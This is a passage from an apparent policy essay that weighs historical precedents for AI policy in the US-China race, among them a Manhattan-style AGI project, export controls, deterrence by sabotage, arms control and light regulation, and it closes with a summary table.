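Rivalry could still speed up AI by changing rules and approvals, even when the state provides little of the money. If officials halve a one-year wait for permits because they fear China, a data centre starts work six months earlier, and the company still pays for everything. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for faster approvals. Fear of China is a more convincing cause here than it is for the repeal of Biden's order, because a general dislike of regulation does not explain why data centres should get priority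 over other buildings. The industry's lobbying and hopes of economic growth could also explain the priority.

The effect of looser safety rules is probably smaller, because the United States had few binding federal rules on frontier AI to remove. Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their plans and test results, which would have taken little time. Fear of China may have mattered more by discouraging Congress from passing new rules. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can say which laws Congress would otherwise have passed or how much they would have slowed companies down.

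## Policies argued from the earlier programmes

People who want governments to act on AI often point to an earlier programme that worked. History can show that a policy succeeded once, but anyone who wants to repeat it also has to show that the conditions behind its success hold for AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz views them more favourably, partly because scholars learn something useful when they work out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

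### A national project on the Manhattan model

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence purchasing. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a project waiting for electrical transformers could receive them before other customers.

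Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had in the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Companies did much of the work on the bomb, and DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the government owned the plant and everything it produced, whereas the commission left the details of an AGI project to the executive branch.

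The commission later also urged Congress to fund an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters article cited by Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on how China uses data and on its attempt to control every stage of AI from chips to models.

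The best argument for a national project is that it would concentrate resources. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI chips would bring progress in computing power forward by about a year. Kuiken argued that China could surprise the United States at any time, so the government should not wait for its intelligence agencies to find that China is ahead. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objects that the commission's call for a race rests on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken's argument partly answers this, since proof might come too late. But the same argument would justify a crash programme whatever the evidence, as fear of a missile gap once did. It is a better argument for improving intelligence on China than for a public race that China might then join.

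The Manhattan Project also depended on secrecy. The US Army built closed towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years and set up a counterintelligence network to watch the workers, but Soviet spies still got in. AI companies would be harder to seal off, because they sell access to their models and their researchers often change employers. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by an Army general and a CSIS researcher, accepts that AI needs a network of firms more than secluded scientists. They propose that the Army help build data centres and power plants and help companies guard them. This version fits AI better because it keeps the construction work and drops the secret laboratory. They also want the Army to avoid speeding up an arms race, but that would be difficult for a programme named after the Manhattan Project.

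The bomb's designers had a clear goal, too. They needed enough uranium-235 or plutonium and a way to set it off. Martin and Halina point out that after the first test everyone knew the designers had succeeded. No such test exists for AGI. The commission defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A contractor might meet the first standard years before the second. Martin and Halina's related objection, that AI lacked settled scientific principles, is weaker now than when they made it in about 2019. Companies now know how to make models more capable by adding data and computing power, although they still cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do.

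The biggest difference is who owns and buys the technology. The wartime government was the only customer for a bomb and could direct the country's physicists to build one. Frontier AI companies own their models, rent or own their chips, and have millions of paying customers. A government that pooled the chips would have to take some of them from those customers or compensate the companies. Pooling would also end the competition between American companies, which drives much of their effort. Supporters could cite the government's wartime takeovers of private factories as a precedent, but the war justified those takeovers.

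A national project might also build something nobody can control. When Axios raised this risk with Kuiken, he said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's government. His answer doesn't address whether anyone could control AGI. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a better answer in 2024, arguing that a country with a large lead could give up part of it to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues respond that this assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would prioritize safety once it was ahead. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

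The scientists on such a project could not count on controlling how their work was used either. Martin and Halina recall the Franck Report of 1945, in which physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the atomic bomb as a weapon. Two months later, the government dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The state as first buyer and research funder

Missile and spacecraft orders made early chips affordable, and ARPA's loosely defined grants helped create time-sharing and the ARPANET. Some people conclude that governments should buy AI early and fund research generously without dictating the results.

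Unlike early chips, general-purpose language models do not need a first buyer, because businesses and households already pay for them on a large scale. Tools for checking whether an AI system is safe might need one, and so might AI for languages with few speakers.

Companies in countries that are behind in AI may also need the state as a first buyer. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) recommends that governments outside the United States and China use public purchasing to support domestic AI. According to a study it cites, the British state funds computing and research but does not connect them to public bodies that could become the first customers. Vietnam's strategy is better coordinated, combining support for its leading technology firm, FPT, with foreign partnerships and research on local-language models.

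Buying from a weak domestic supplier can leave schools and hospitals with worse software, and the supplier may never catch up. Britain's Alvey Programme did not save ICL, for instance. Supporters of buying domestically can reply that the US government bought chips from several competing firms and demanded parts that worked. A government could do the same with AI and stop buying from firms that fall short.

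The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that the United States had no competitive alternative to China's cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and recommended building one. The comparison with chips is only partly useful here, because large orders made chips cheaper to produce, while copying a finished model already costs almost nothing. Public money would mainly have to pay for training each new model, so the funding might have to continue indefinitely.

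The case for flexible research funding is stronger. Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that the atomic bomb grew out of decades of basic research, openness among allies and America's ability to attract foreign scientists. They think China is now applying these lessons better than the United States. In *A New Endless Frontier*, SCSP (2026) asks what an AI-age version of Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, which argued for government support of basic science, would recommend.

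This policy requires useful ideas that companies are unwilling to fund, and researchers free to pursue them. Universities may now struggle to find such researchers, because AI companies pay far more and have far more computing power. But ARPA's computing office and the Canadian programme on neural networks needed only small budgets, because both backed work that others neglected. A small public programme today could likewise study alternatives to current methods, or safety problems that no company has a commercial reason to solve.

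The studies of open Air Force awards and civilian research spending also support giving researchers freedom. The Genesis Mission may give them less time, since it drops projects after short trials. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that some scientists fear this will hurt long-term basic research. Canada's example shows that flexible funding does not require a foreign rival, although a rival may make legislators more willing to pay.

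### Secrecy and export controls

Britain hid its code-breaking from Germany, and Western countries kept their best computers from the Soviet Union. The corresponding AI policies are protecting American models from theft and denying China advanced chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the committee is right, better protection could slow China considerably. But its members were arguing for restrictions, and Chinese companies have also made their own advances. At a June hearing, some witnesses told Congress that decades of technology theft had strengthened China, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing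 warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

Secrecy works only if a country can use a technology without revealing it. The Germans never saw Colossus, which stood in a guarded building and had few users. An AI company that sells public access to its model lets rivals query it too. Guards and security checks can protect the model's weights but cannot prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs. To prevent that, the company has to detect suspicious customers or limit what the model shows its users, and both measures also inconvenience honest users.

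Secrecy can harm the country that practises it. Hatz cites a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. She also describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried, with limited or unclear success, to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission. The case for secrecy is strongest when a finding is narrow and publishing it would do immediate harm, as with a flaw in a widely used cipher. Keeping a whole field secret would also slow the people trying to make it safe.

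Export controls can be useful even if they only delay a rival. They cause a delay if the rival needs the restricted goods and cannot soon replace them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report recommended more experts and enforcement agents for the US office that runs them, and a task force to judge how well the controls work.

Suppose that controls leave China with a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise have, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. China would need about 2.3 halvings to make up for the shortage (2^2.3 ≈ 5), a delay of about 19 months. If Chinese factories then made enough chips to give China half the computing power it would have without controls, one halving would be enough and the delay would shrink to eight months.

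The main objection to controls is that they encourage the rival to build its own industry. Studies of earlier restrictions partly support this, since some domestic suppliers of the targeted Chinese firms did more research, though the firms themselves did worse. A country can also respond by copying foreign designs and stay behind for decades, as the Soviet Union did, though Soviet computing had many other problems. Supporters of controls answer that even a temporary delay is valuable if the leading country uses the time well. This is hard to reconcile with US policy, because the Trump administration repeatedly changed its mind about restricting chips, as the Bennett School essay notes. Frequent changes give China a reason to develop substitutes but don't impose the full delay.

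### Deterrence, arms control and a halt

Nuclear history also provides models for restraining a race. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

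The proposal is attractive partly because it requires neither trust nor a treaty. But a state would have to act before its rival succeeded, so it would need to know how far the rival had got. Nuclear deterrence does not require this, because it threatens retaliation after an attack, which nobody could miss. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless work. They think either might take that risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The threat would therefore be least believable early on, when a project was easiest to stop, and most dangerous near the end. A race could also increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, turns into war.

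Arms control relies on agreement between states. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to a RAND study that Hatz discusses, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that froze an American lead would probably fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan. "Chips for Peace" proposes attracting countries to an agreement by sharing the benefits of AI among those that regulate it and denying chips to those that stay out. Critics say that such clubs can entrench the advantage of countries already ahead.

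Each side also has to be able to check that the other is complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors did this under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI model might do. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

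A partial answer is to monitor chips instead of models. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the problem could become as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments developed the methods early. Large data centres are hard to hide, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Inspectors also cannot tell from a building's power use whether its chips are being used to train a new model or serve customers. And chip controls cannot undo the copying of a model's weights.

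These problems get worse the longer a halt lasts. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a project needs 100,000 advanced chips today and the requirement halves every year, it would need 12,500 after three years, which inspectors might still find, but fewer than 100 after ten. A halt of a few years therefore looks much more feasible than a permanent ban, though it would also need a plan for using the time.

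Rendall and colleagues put more hope in safety research, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Hatz notes Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing more complex safety technology requires greater trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Some AI safety methods could be just as revealing, but a country can publish the others without waiting for a treaty.

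Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal limits on military AI may be premature and that governments could start with confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities easier to understand without restricting them. Nuclear arms control is itself in a poor state, as New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Light regulation because a rival will not wait

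One argument against American AI safety rules is that they only help China win if China will not slow down. Randall Schriver, then the USCC's vice chair, gave Axios a mild version of this argument in February 2025. He did not think the Trump administration was completely opposed to regulating AI, but he was more worried that the country would be "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

The argument depends on the assumptions that Abiri disputes, and also on the rival not loosening its own rules in response. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of building AGI first and a 10 percent chance that its AGI would cause a disaster. Its chance of winning safely is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54 percent. If looser rules raised its chance of being first to 65 percent and the risk of disaster to 15 percent, its chance of winning safely would rise to 55 percent. But if the rival also loosened its rules,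 the first country's chance of being first might fall back to 60 percent while the risk stayed at 15 percent. Its chance of winning safely would then be 51 percent, and the rival's AGI would be more dangerous.

Earlier programmes give little support to the argument that a country in a race cannot pause for safety. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. NASA did not send another crew into space for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and the United States still reached the moon first. Apollo shows that a government in an intense race can put safety first for a time and win, though not that a country can always wait without losing, because the Soviet Union had also suspended crewed flights after a fatal accident.

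The United States also regulated civilian nuclear power for much of the Cold War. Some scholars in Hatz's review want to apply a principle from nuclear safety to AI, under which a developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit before proceeding. A defender of light regulation could reply that nuclear power was not the technology states were competing over, and that heavy rules may have held it back. That is a good reason to choose rules that reduce the risk of a disaster without much delay, but not to avoid rules altogether.

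| Policy | Precedent | What must also be true of AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AGI project | Manhattan Project | The state can define the goal and take control of chips and experts | Weak. Pooling chips could save time, but companies own them and nobody agrees on a test for AGI |
| State as first buyer | Missile and Apollo chips | Private customers will not yet pay | Weak for general-purpose models, better for specialised tools |
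| Flexible research funding | ARPA | Companies neglect useful ideas | Fairly good, with or without a rival |
| Secrecy | Code-breaking | A country can use AI without revealing how to copy it | Mixed. Better for narrow findings than for models on public sale |
| Export controls | Cold War trade restrictions | The rival cannot quickly replace the goods | Moderate for delay, weak for a lasting lead |
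| Deterrence by sabotage | Nuclear deterrence | States can see a dangerous project in time and stop it | Very weak, because nobody has tried it |
| Arms control or a halt | Nuclear treaties | Both sides gain, and each can check on the other | Mixed. Monitoring chips may work for a few years |
| Light regulation | Few close precedents | Rules cause serious delay and the rival will not loosen its own | Weak |
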